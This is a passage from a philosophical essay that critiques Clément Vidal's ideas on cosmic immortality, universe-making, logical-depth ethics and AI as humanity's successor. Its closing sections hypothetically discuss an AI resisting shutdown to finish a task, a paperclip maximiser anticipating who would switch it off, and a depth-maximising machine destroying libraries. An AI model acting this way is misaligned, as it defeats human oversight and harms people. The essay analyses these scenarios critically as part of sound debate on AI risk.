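Frank Tipler, another physicist, proposed the opposite, unlimited energy in a finite time. If the universe stopped expanding and collapsed in a Big Crunch, a civilisation could use the energy of the collapse to think faster and faster, fitting in infinitely many thoughts before the end. Tipler called this end the omega point, borrowing the term from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and expected its computers to resurrect everyone who ever lived. The cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book a "masterpiece of pseudoscience". Vidal thinks the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating refuted the theory, and he doubts that such advanced minds would bother to resurrect us.

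The refutation is less secure than it was when Vidal wrote. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, and its first three years of data suggest that dark energy is weakening. If so, there is a remote possibility that expansion might eventually reverse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. The cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also points to changing dark energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either.

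In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the bolder claim that the universe's expansion isn't accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) describes astronomers' relief.

If dark energy faded away without a collapse, Dyson's civilisation would no longer face a minimum temperature, but the problems of broken clocks and full memories would remain. A collapse would restore Tipler's assumption and rule out Dyson's, since hibernation needs an endless cold future. That alone would not make Tipler's theory work, because someone would still have to build a computer that works at ever higher temperatures. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* concludes that nothing could survive the passage from a Big Crunch to a new Big Bang.

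### Making new universes

Vidal's preferred answer to ageing is reproduction, as in biology. Cosmological artificial selection is the speculation that intelligent life makes new universes that can also produce intelligence. It builds on the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection. Smolin supposes that each black hole produces a universe whose physical constants, such as the masses of particles, differ slightly from its parent's. Universes with more black holes leave more offspring, so after many generations most universes should have constants that favour black holes. The theory therefore predicts that most changes to our universe's constants should reduce the number of black holes. Smolin lists eight changes that would do so and knows of none that would clearly increase the number, though other physicists have disputed this.

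Life is only a by-product in Smolin's theory. Louis Crane (1994) and Edward Harrison (1995) gave life a role by suggesting that civilisations make black holes or universes. In Vidal's version, a very advanced civilisation first simulates many universes with different constants and selects those in which complexity grows. It then uses the best set of constants to make a real universe, perhaps inside a black hole. The new universe starts with a fresh supply of free energy. Intelligence evolves there, discovers that its own universe will die, and makes another.

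Vidal compares this with the "disposable soma" theory of ageing, which holds that organisms do better to spend energy on reproduction than on maintaining their bodies for ever. In this analogy, stars and galaxies correspond to the mortal body and the physical constants to the genes. He therefore expects advanced civilisations to put much energy into making universes and little into preserving this one.

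The makers of a new universe die with the old one. The new universe would have its own space and time, and Vidal thinks this rules out sending messages into it. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* concludes that no civilisation can last for ever, even in principle, and considers sending messages to later ones instead. Vaas reports that black holes would almost certainly intercept any message sent to the new regions of space that form naturally. So Vidal's cosmological immortality preserves a recipe for producing new people, memories and cultures, but saves none of the existing ones.

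### Checking that the next universe is fertile

Creating a universe that produced no universe-makers would only postpone the end by one generation. Vidal compares this to having a single sterile child. The most advanced minds he imagines therefore want assurance that their universe will have descendants forever, and he suggests three ways they could get it.

The first is statistical and involves simulating many universes and counting how many reproduce. As Vidal says, this always leaves some chance of failure, and over infinitely many generations even a small chance is fatal. If each universe makes one successor and 99.9% of successors are fertile, the line has a less than even chance of lasting 700 generations. Having two offspring per universe would help far more than better simulations. With the same 99.9% success rate and independent failures, the chance that the line ever dies out falls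 to about one in a million. The remaining danger is a flaw in the offspring's shared blueprint.

The second way is model checking, which engineers use to prove that a program can never reach a forbidden state. Vidal admits that it is demanding even for very simple systems and probably unrealistic for a universe. He also suspects that no ordinary computer could decide whether a universe is fertile, however long it ran. His third way is therefore hypercomputation, which would use machines that can answer questions ordinary computers can't. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible. Even a perfect proof would apply only to the model, and the makers could hardly check the real universe once it had separated from theirs.

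### Energy, causes and tests

Vidal finds the energy question "exquisitely difficult". Energy can't come from nothing, and free energy runs down, so an infinite chain of universes seems to need an infinite supply. His best reply is that the extreme density at a universe's birth might wipe out all trace of the old disorder. This is more a hope than an argument, but making a universe may take less energy than one would expect. Vaas describes calculations in which a bubble of about 10 kilograms, at enormous density, inflates into a universe that creates its own space. From outside, it would look like a microscopic black hole that quickly evaporates. The problem is concentrating that much energy in such a tiny volume. Doing so without relying on an extremely unlikely quantum event would also require negative energy, which quantum theory seems to restrict severely.

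Vaas's main objection is that if engineers set our constants, somebody must still explain the universe in which the engineers evolved, and they are more complex than what they are supposed to explain. Vidal replies that every theory of origins faces a similar question, including theories based on God, a multiverse or a final law of physics. He prefers a cycle with no first universe, in which the constants never get better from one generation to the next. This is consistent, but if nothing improves, selection can't explain how the constants came to suit life, which was the attraction of Smolin's theory. Vidal can drop the claim that engineers made our universe and keep his ethics, because people could aim to make universes even if nobody made ours.

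Vidal concedes that the scenario is philosophy and not yet science. James Gardner, who developed a similar idea, offered four predictions, including success in the search for extraterrestrials and the emergence of intelligence beyond the human level. Vidal rightly calls these too general, since either could happen in a universe that nobody designed. A goal doesn't have to be testable as a theory does, but a civilisation about to use up its stars in pursuit of a goal would want evidence that it could work. Vaas thinks making universes is either too difficult or something that happens naturally, earlier and more often. In the second case, evolution would continue without our help.

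Vidal hopes that astronomers might already be looking at evidence. In some pairs of stars, a dense object such as a white dwarf or neutron star pulls gas from its companion. He suggests that some of these objects are stellivores (in 2013 he wrote "starivores") feeding on their companions, perhaps to prepare for making universes. CLEA lists a paper in which he describes such pairs as "macroscopic metabolic systems". But gravity explains the flow of gas without life, and taking in fuel and giving off waste is weak evidence of metabolism, because a candle does both. Vidal has offered a prize for proving or refuting the hypothesis. In 2024 he also suggested looking for signs that somebody is steering certain pulsars, which are fast-spinning neutron stars. So far no observation of these systems has required an explanation beyond ordinary astrophysics.

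### Is continuing for ever good?

Vidal moves from each kind of immortality on his list to the next mainly because the earlier one doesn't last long enough. This assumes that an eventual end spoils what came before. Thomas Nagel's classic reply in *The Absurd* (1971) is that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning it doesn't matter now that it won't matter then. A cure for a painful disease is worth having even if the Sun later destroys every record of it.

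Vidal doesn't really believe duration is enough either. He considers what he calls "metaphysical immortality", the idea that our matter and energy will always exist in some form, and remarks that this would hardly comfort someone who will be murdered tomorrow. So he cares what continues, though his formula for the ultimate good doesn't specify it.

The problem is more acute if, as Vaas considers possible, space is infinite and any region of it can be in only finitely many states. Every arrangement of matter would then occur infinitely often, and the nearest exact copy of you would be about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. Every civilisation would die, but life would always exist somewhere, so Vaas concludes that nobody would need to make universes. Vidal could answer that life elsewhere doesn't continue *our* evolution. But the most developed minds he describes are supposed to have outgrown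 attachment to their own species and even their own universe, so it is hard to see why they would insist on continuing their own line of descent.

A fertile universe would presumably also repeat the suffering found on Earth, where evolution has worked through hunger, disease and predators for hundreds of millions of years. This would happen on countless planets before anyone there could do anything about it, and the makers couldn't intervene because they would have lost contact at the start. Someone who thinks wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life would regard an endless series of such universes as the worst possible outcome.

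Vidal's best answer would be that he wants evolution to move towards cooperation and less violence, not merely to continue. But then the future's value depends on peace and cooperation, and an infinite future is better than a short one only if it contains enough of them.

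## What advanced intelligence should value and do

If an endless future could still be worthless, Vidal needs a way to tell which futures are worth having, and his later answer is complexity. In *Universal Ethics* (2019), Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist at the University of Lille, propose an ethical system that any agent able to judge value could adopt, whether a human, an organisation, a robot or an extraterrestrial. They want it to explain the value of symphonies, theories and species as well as people, and to determine whether a civilisation may destroy a newly found planet full of life.

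### From energy to computation

In 2013 Vidal used Chaisson's measure, the power flowing through each kilogram of a system, as evidence that evolution has a direction. He and Delahaye now reject it as a measure of complexity because it leaves out computation. Since the 1960s, the number of computations possible per unit of energy has doubled about every 18 months, so a new chip can do far more than an old one on the same power. The measure would also give a finished painting zero complexity, because no energy flows through it. Counting the energy used to make a thing works no better, since an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to produce but is a simple lump of metal.

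Their replacement comes from theoretical computer science, where any digital description of an object is a string of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Random strings score highest, so this can't be what people admire in a symphony. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is roughly the *time* the shortest program takes to run. Consider three strings of a million digits each:

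- **All zeros.** The program is short and finishes almost at once, so the string is shallow.
- **Random digits.** There is no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the digits and copy them out. It is long but quick, and the string is again shallow.
- **The first million digits of π.** The program is short but has to do a great deal of arithmetic, so the string is deep.

Vidal and Delahaye treat depth as a measure of organized complexity, which is structure that takes a long computation to produce. Because books are deep and blank paper is not, this measure corrects a flaw in thermoethics, which offered almost no way to distinguish burning a library from burning blank paper.

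Bennett's own definition of depth is stricter than Vidal and Delahaye's, which counts only the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for a string is 1,000 bits long and runs for a year, while a 1,003-bit program prints the same string in a second. The string is very deep by Vidal and Delahaye's definition. Bennett's uses the fastest program that prints the string and cannot be shortened by more than a chosen number of bits, so with any reasonable margin the string is shallow. Vidal and Delahaye offer their version as a first approximation, and they could adopt Bennett's without changing the rest of their theory.

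Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", which states that a quick process is very unlikely to turn shallow things into deep ones. Vidal and Delahaye think this law could have refuted spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things arise from dead matter within days. Copying is exempt because it starts from something already deep, as when a printer reproduces a novel in minutes from a surviving copy.

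### Three imperatives and five ways to share

From this they derive three imperatives: preserve organized complexity, augment it, and "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments it. Under the first, destroying the last copy of a book is much worse than destroying one of a hundred, and a member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a common one. Sometimes it is enough to preserve a function. The loss of vacuum-tube computers, for example, matters little because newer machines can do the same work.

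Recursive promotion works in levels, each supporting the one before it. A composer writes a piece, somebody records it, somebody else founds a library to keep the recording, and a citizen supports a government that taxes people to pay for libraries. The lock on the library door is simple but protects a great deal of complexity. Energy matters similarly because intelligent beings can use it to build complex things.

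"More complexity" is ambiguous once there are several people, countries or planets to consider. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals. Suppose three people have depths of 8, 5 and 1 in one world, and 5, 5 and 4 in another. Four of the goals rank these worlds as follows:

| Goal | 8, 5, 1 | 5, 5, 4 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum (additive) | 14 | 14 | Tie |
| Highest minimum (egalitarian) | 1 | 4 | Second |
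| Highest maximum (elitist) | 8 | 5 | First |
| Highest product (Nashian) | 40 | 100 | Second |

The remaining goal, which they call global, is to maximise the depth of everything taken together. It counts duplicates roughly once, so the separate numbers alone don't determine the ranking. If the two fives were identical copies, the second world would lose much of its value.

Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between the goals. They reply, correctly, that someone who wants to maximise happiness has to make the same choice. But much of the disagreement in ethics and politics is about whether to help the worst off or push the best further. A machine that could measure depth perfectly would still need somebody to tell it which goal to pursue.

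### Problems with depth

No program can compute the logical depth of every string. Vidal and Delahaye answer that Kolmogorov complexity has the same limitation, yet engineers approximate it for practical jobs such as filtering spam. But logical depth is harder to approximate. Finding a shorter program for a string always improves the estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, because the estimate can only fall towards the true value. Depth depends on how long the program runs, and a shorter program may take more or less time, so finding one can move the estimate in either direction.

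One of Vidal and Delahaye's own examples raises a deeper doubt about valuing things by their depth. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians laboured over large tables of prime numbers. Computers can now regenerate such tables quickly, so Vidal and Delahaye say that the right decision has changed from "keep" to "delete". But the table's depth has not changed, since it depends on the steps in a fixed computation and not on how fast anyone can carry them out. The table was worth keeping because people had a use for it and replacing it took a lot of work.

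Happiness has only a derivative place in this ethics. Vidal and Delahaye write that pleasure and pain evolved to help organisms survive, and that happy people tend to build up their abilities and relationships. But if two operations left a patient in the same condition and only one used an anaesthetic, almost everyone would say the other was much worse because it hurt. Vidal and Delahaye could object to it only if the pain did some further damage to the patient's structure.

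They also see that a strict application would value a genius above an average person, which is close to Freitas's corollary that more ordered beings have more rights. They avoid this conclusion by arguing that unequal worth would cause serious social and political difficulties, and that equal rights fit best with democracy and "global social efficiency". That argument may persuade humans who have to live together, but it gives much less protection against a machine that does not depend on human society, and they wrote partly for such machines.

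They accept that people should prefer totalitarian societies if those societies were better at preserving and creating complexity at every level. They think the evidence favours democracies, which seem better for diversity, art and science. They may well be right about the evidence, but most opponents of dictatorship would still oppose it even if it preserved and created more complexity than democracy.

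### A machine that maximises depth

Vidal and Delahaye suggest that it may be possible and desirable to make the growth of organized complexity the "utility function", the quantity an agent tries to maximise. A machine built to do this could start computing digits of π. The program that generates them is short, and the string would generally get deeper as it grew. Given enough time and power, the string would become deeper than any library the machine had cleared away to make room for more processors. The third imperative would not stop the machine, because building more processors promotes more computation. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that digits of π aren't worth storing because anyone can recompute them, but they would then be judging the digits by the effort of recomputing them and by their usefulness, which depth was supposed to replace.

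The case resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, compares that story to the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he needed to eat. Heylighen sees the same problem in social science, where Goodhart's law holds that the more people treat a number as a target, the worse it measures what they wanted. For example, universities that judge scientists by how much they publish get more papers of lower quality. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write down a complete utility function for the real world, because too many things matter and they affect one another.

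Vidal has made much the same criticism himself. In *Ethics and Complexity*, he and Heylighen object to theories on which people should maximise a fixed measure of benefit, partly because a goal can become irrelevant while somebody is pursuing it. They add that evaluating every possible course of action would exhaust the universe's computing resources. These objections seem to apply to logical depth too.

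Vidal and Heylighen propose a more modest alternative, an ethics for all moral agents, including AI systems and organisations. They start from the principle that what is best for a part is usually not best for the whole. A passenger who never buys a ticket saves money, but if everyone did this there would be no buses. Ethics therefore has to find rules and controls that reconcile the two. This is a more promising goal for machine designers than maximising depth, because it takes the interests of the parts into account. But Vidal and Heylighen spend most of the chapter on the faults of existing theories and leave their own principles to a later paper. They are also unfair to consequentialists, most of whom weigh probable outcomes without claiming to foresee them all.

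### Humanity as the first root

An ethics that values complexity wherever it occurs does not guarantee humans a place in the future. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal borrows an image from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, comparing humanity to the first root of a grapevine and our culture and technology to its branches. A young vine has one central stem. Over the years its branches put down their own roots, and after two decades the original trunk has rotted away while the vine lives on.

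This comparison makes the end of humanity sound gentler than it might be. A vine feels nothing when its trunk rots, and it remains the same plant. Machines that outlived us might not carry on what we care about, but the comparison assumes they would.

Vidal also raises the charge of "speciesism", an unethical attachment to one's own kind. He credits the term to Mark Lupisella in 2009, but the psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970 to condemn how people treat animals. Ryder objected that we ignore their suffering, which is a reason to care about more individuals but not to care less about humans.

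His statistical argument is worse. About 99.9% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so Vidal gives humanity a 0.1% chance of continuing into the far future. But those extinctions are spread over billions of years, so the percentage doesn't measure the risk in any particular period. Vidal's other figure, that mammal species last a million years on average, is more useful. If the risk of extinction stayed constant at the rate this implies, humans would have about a 90% chance of surviving the next 100,000 years and a 37% chance of surviving the next million. The chance would fall to 0.1% only after about seven million years. Even this calculation treats us as typical mammals, though we are more widespread and have far more powerful weapons. Vidal says that none of this is a reason to hasten our own extinction.

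### Parents of AI

In *Interview with Clement Vidal / Part 2* (Houle, 2023), conducted a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Vidal said people should see the creation of AI as "an act of generosity" rather than fear it as an external threat. In his view, they are giving their own cognitive abilities to other media, which can speed them up and spread them around the world. He had developed this idea in an earlier paper, listed by CLEA as *Distributing Cognition: from Local Brains to the Global Brain*, which argues that global intelligence grows as people hand over functions such as memory, navigation and vision, and even emotions and actions. The paper ends with a short science fiction story set in 2060.

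This is an attractive way to think about AI, but if Heylighen is right that language models cannot feel or suffer, the gift benefits only the people who use or sell them.

Vidal also told Houle that we should try to be AI's parents rather than its opponents. He asked what being a good parent to AI would mean, but left the question open. Part of the answer is presumably to set limits, since Vidal said that handing all our decisions to AI "may not be the smartest choice", at least in the short term. Limiting this to the short term fits the grapevine, because someone who regards humanity as a passing stage could expect to hand over eventually. But we would need some way to tell when AI is ready, and Vidal did not suggest one.

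Vidal is more guarded in his work on the noosphere. In *What is the Noosphere?*, Vidal (2021) describes a possible planetary organism made up of the Earth, its living things, humanity and machines. He takes the biologist and psychologist James Grier Miller's list of 20 functions that living systems perform and asks which of them the planet already has. Satellite navigation gives it a good clock, but it largely lacks a "decider", a system that could govern the whole. He also draws the practical lesson that fossil fuels are a limited reserve inside the organism, not a free supply from outside.

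Vidal warns that rulers have long justified oppression by comparing society to a body. Two recent writers on the human superorganism shock him. One suggests that the theory makes it legitimate to kill outsiders, and the other foresees somebody releasing a contagious virus to reduce fertility. Vidal objects that such ideas call into question "almost inalienable rights to live and to procreate". This is a welcome change from 2013, when he wondered whether research into life extension was growing a "societal cancer". But neither thermoethics nor organized complexity gives individuals such rights, and he seems to have taken them from the human morality he set out to go beyond.

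In *The Noosphere Narrative*, a talk given in Morocco in December 2024, Vidal (2024) criticised people who look forward to a technological singularity, a point at which machines advance beyond human understanding. He said they often have "blind faith" in technology as a saviour. He wants technology to serve the planet, and calls for a "great regulation" to stabilise the Earth's systems.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that formed in 2022, draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar physics. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argue that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up more free energy. They see intelligence and markets as part of this tendency and want people to speed it up, above all by building AI. Vidal shares their hope that intelligence will spread to the stars, but he also took from Ostwald the rule that we should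 treasure free energy. Neither he nor the accelerationists can derive a reason to join the trend from thermodynamics.

### Does intelligence widen concern?

Vidal can accept being replaced because he expects more advanced minds to be morally better as well as more intelligent. His table of developmental stages pairs each way of reasoning with a moral outlook, and both broaden from one stage to the next.

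Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips might understand human suffering better than any doctor, and use that knowledge only to predict who will try to switch it off.

Vidal's evidence comes from humans, who grow up depending on other people and usually have some sympathy for them. Learning more about the world may well extend that sympathy to strangers and animals, but it doesn't follow that learning would create sympathy where there was none. Cooperation within a civilisation doesn't guarantee sympathy for outsiders either, since empires cooperated very effectively at home while they enslaved people abroad. So it wouldn't be enough for Vidal to add that a civilisation must learn to cooperate before it can reach the stars.

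Vidal could fairly reply that Bostrom's thesis is about what is *possible*, and that intelligent beings with monstrous goals might still be rare. But in their joint chapter, Vidal and Heylighen defend evolutionary ethics against the is-ought objection by treating moral rules as human constructions, not as facts independent of us. On that view, a machine that constructed different rules would not be making a mistake that more intelligence could correct.

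Heylighen answers Bostrom more directly. He argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from our writing. An intelligence without values would also face the "frame problem" of having too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which were relevant. He thinks language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, since their goals come from their users. In his view, the real difficulty is getting them to apply the ethical values they have learned.

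The point about relevance is good, but it only requires an intelligence to have values of some kind. A shark, for example, is very good at picking out what matters to it. Human writing also contains the values of swindlers and torturers, and a model has to learn these to predict what such people would say. A machine could also resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, because staying on helps it finish a long task that a user has given it.

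Heylighen's theory also poses a problem for Vidal. It traces values to the needs of living things, which must maintain themselves or die. On this theory, a machine without such needs would not come to want the infinite continuation of evolution just by reasoning about the universe. It would have to learn that wish from people, most of whom don't have it.
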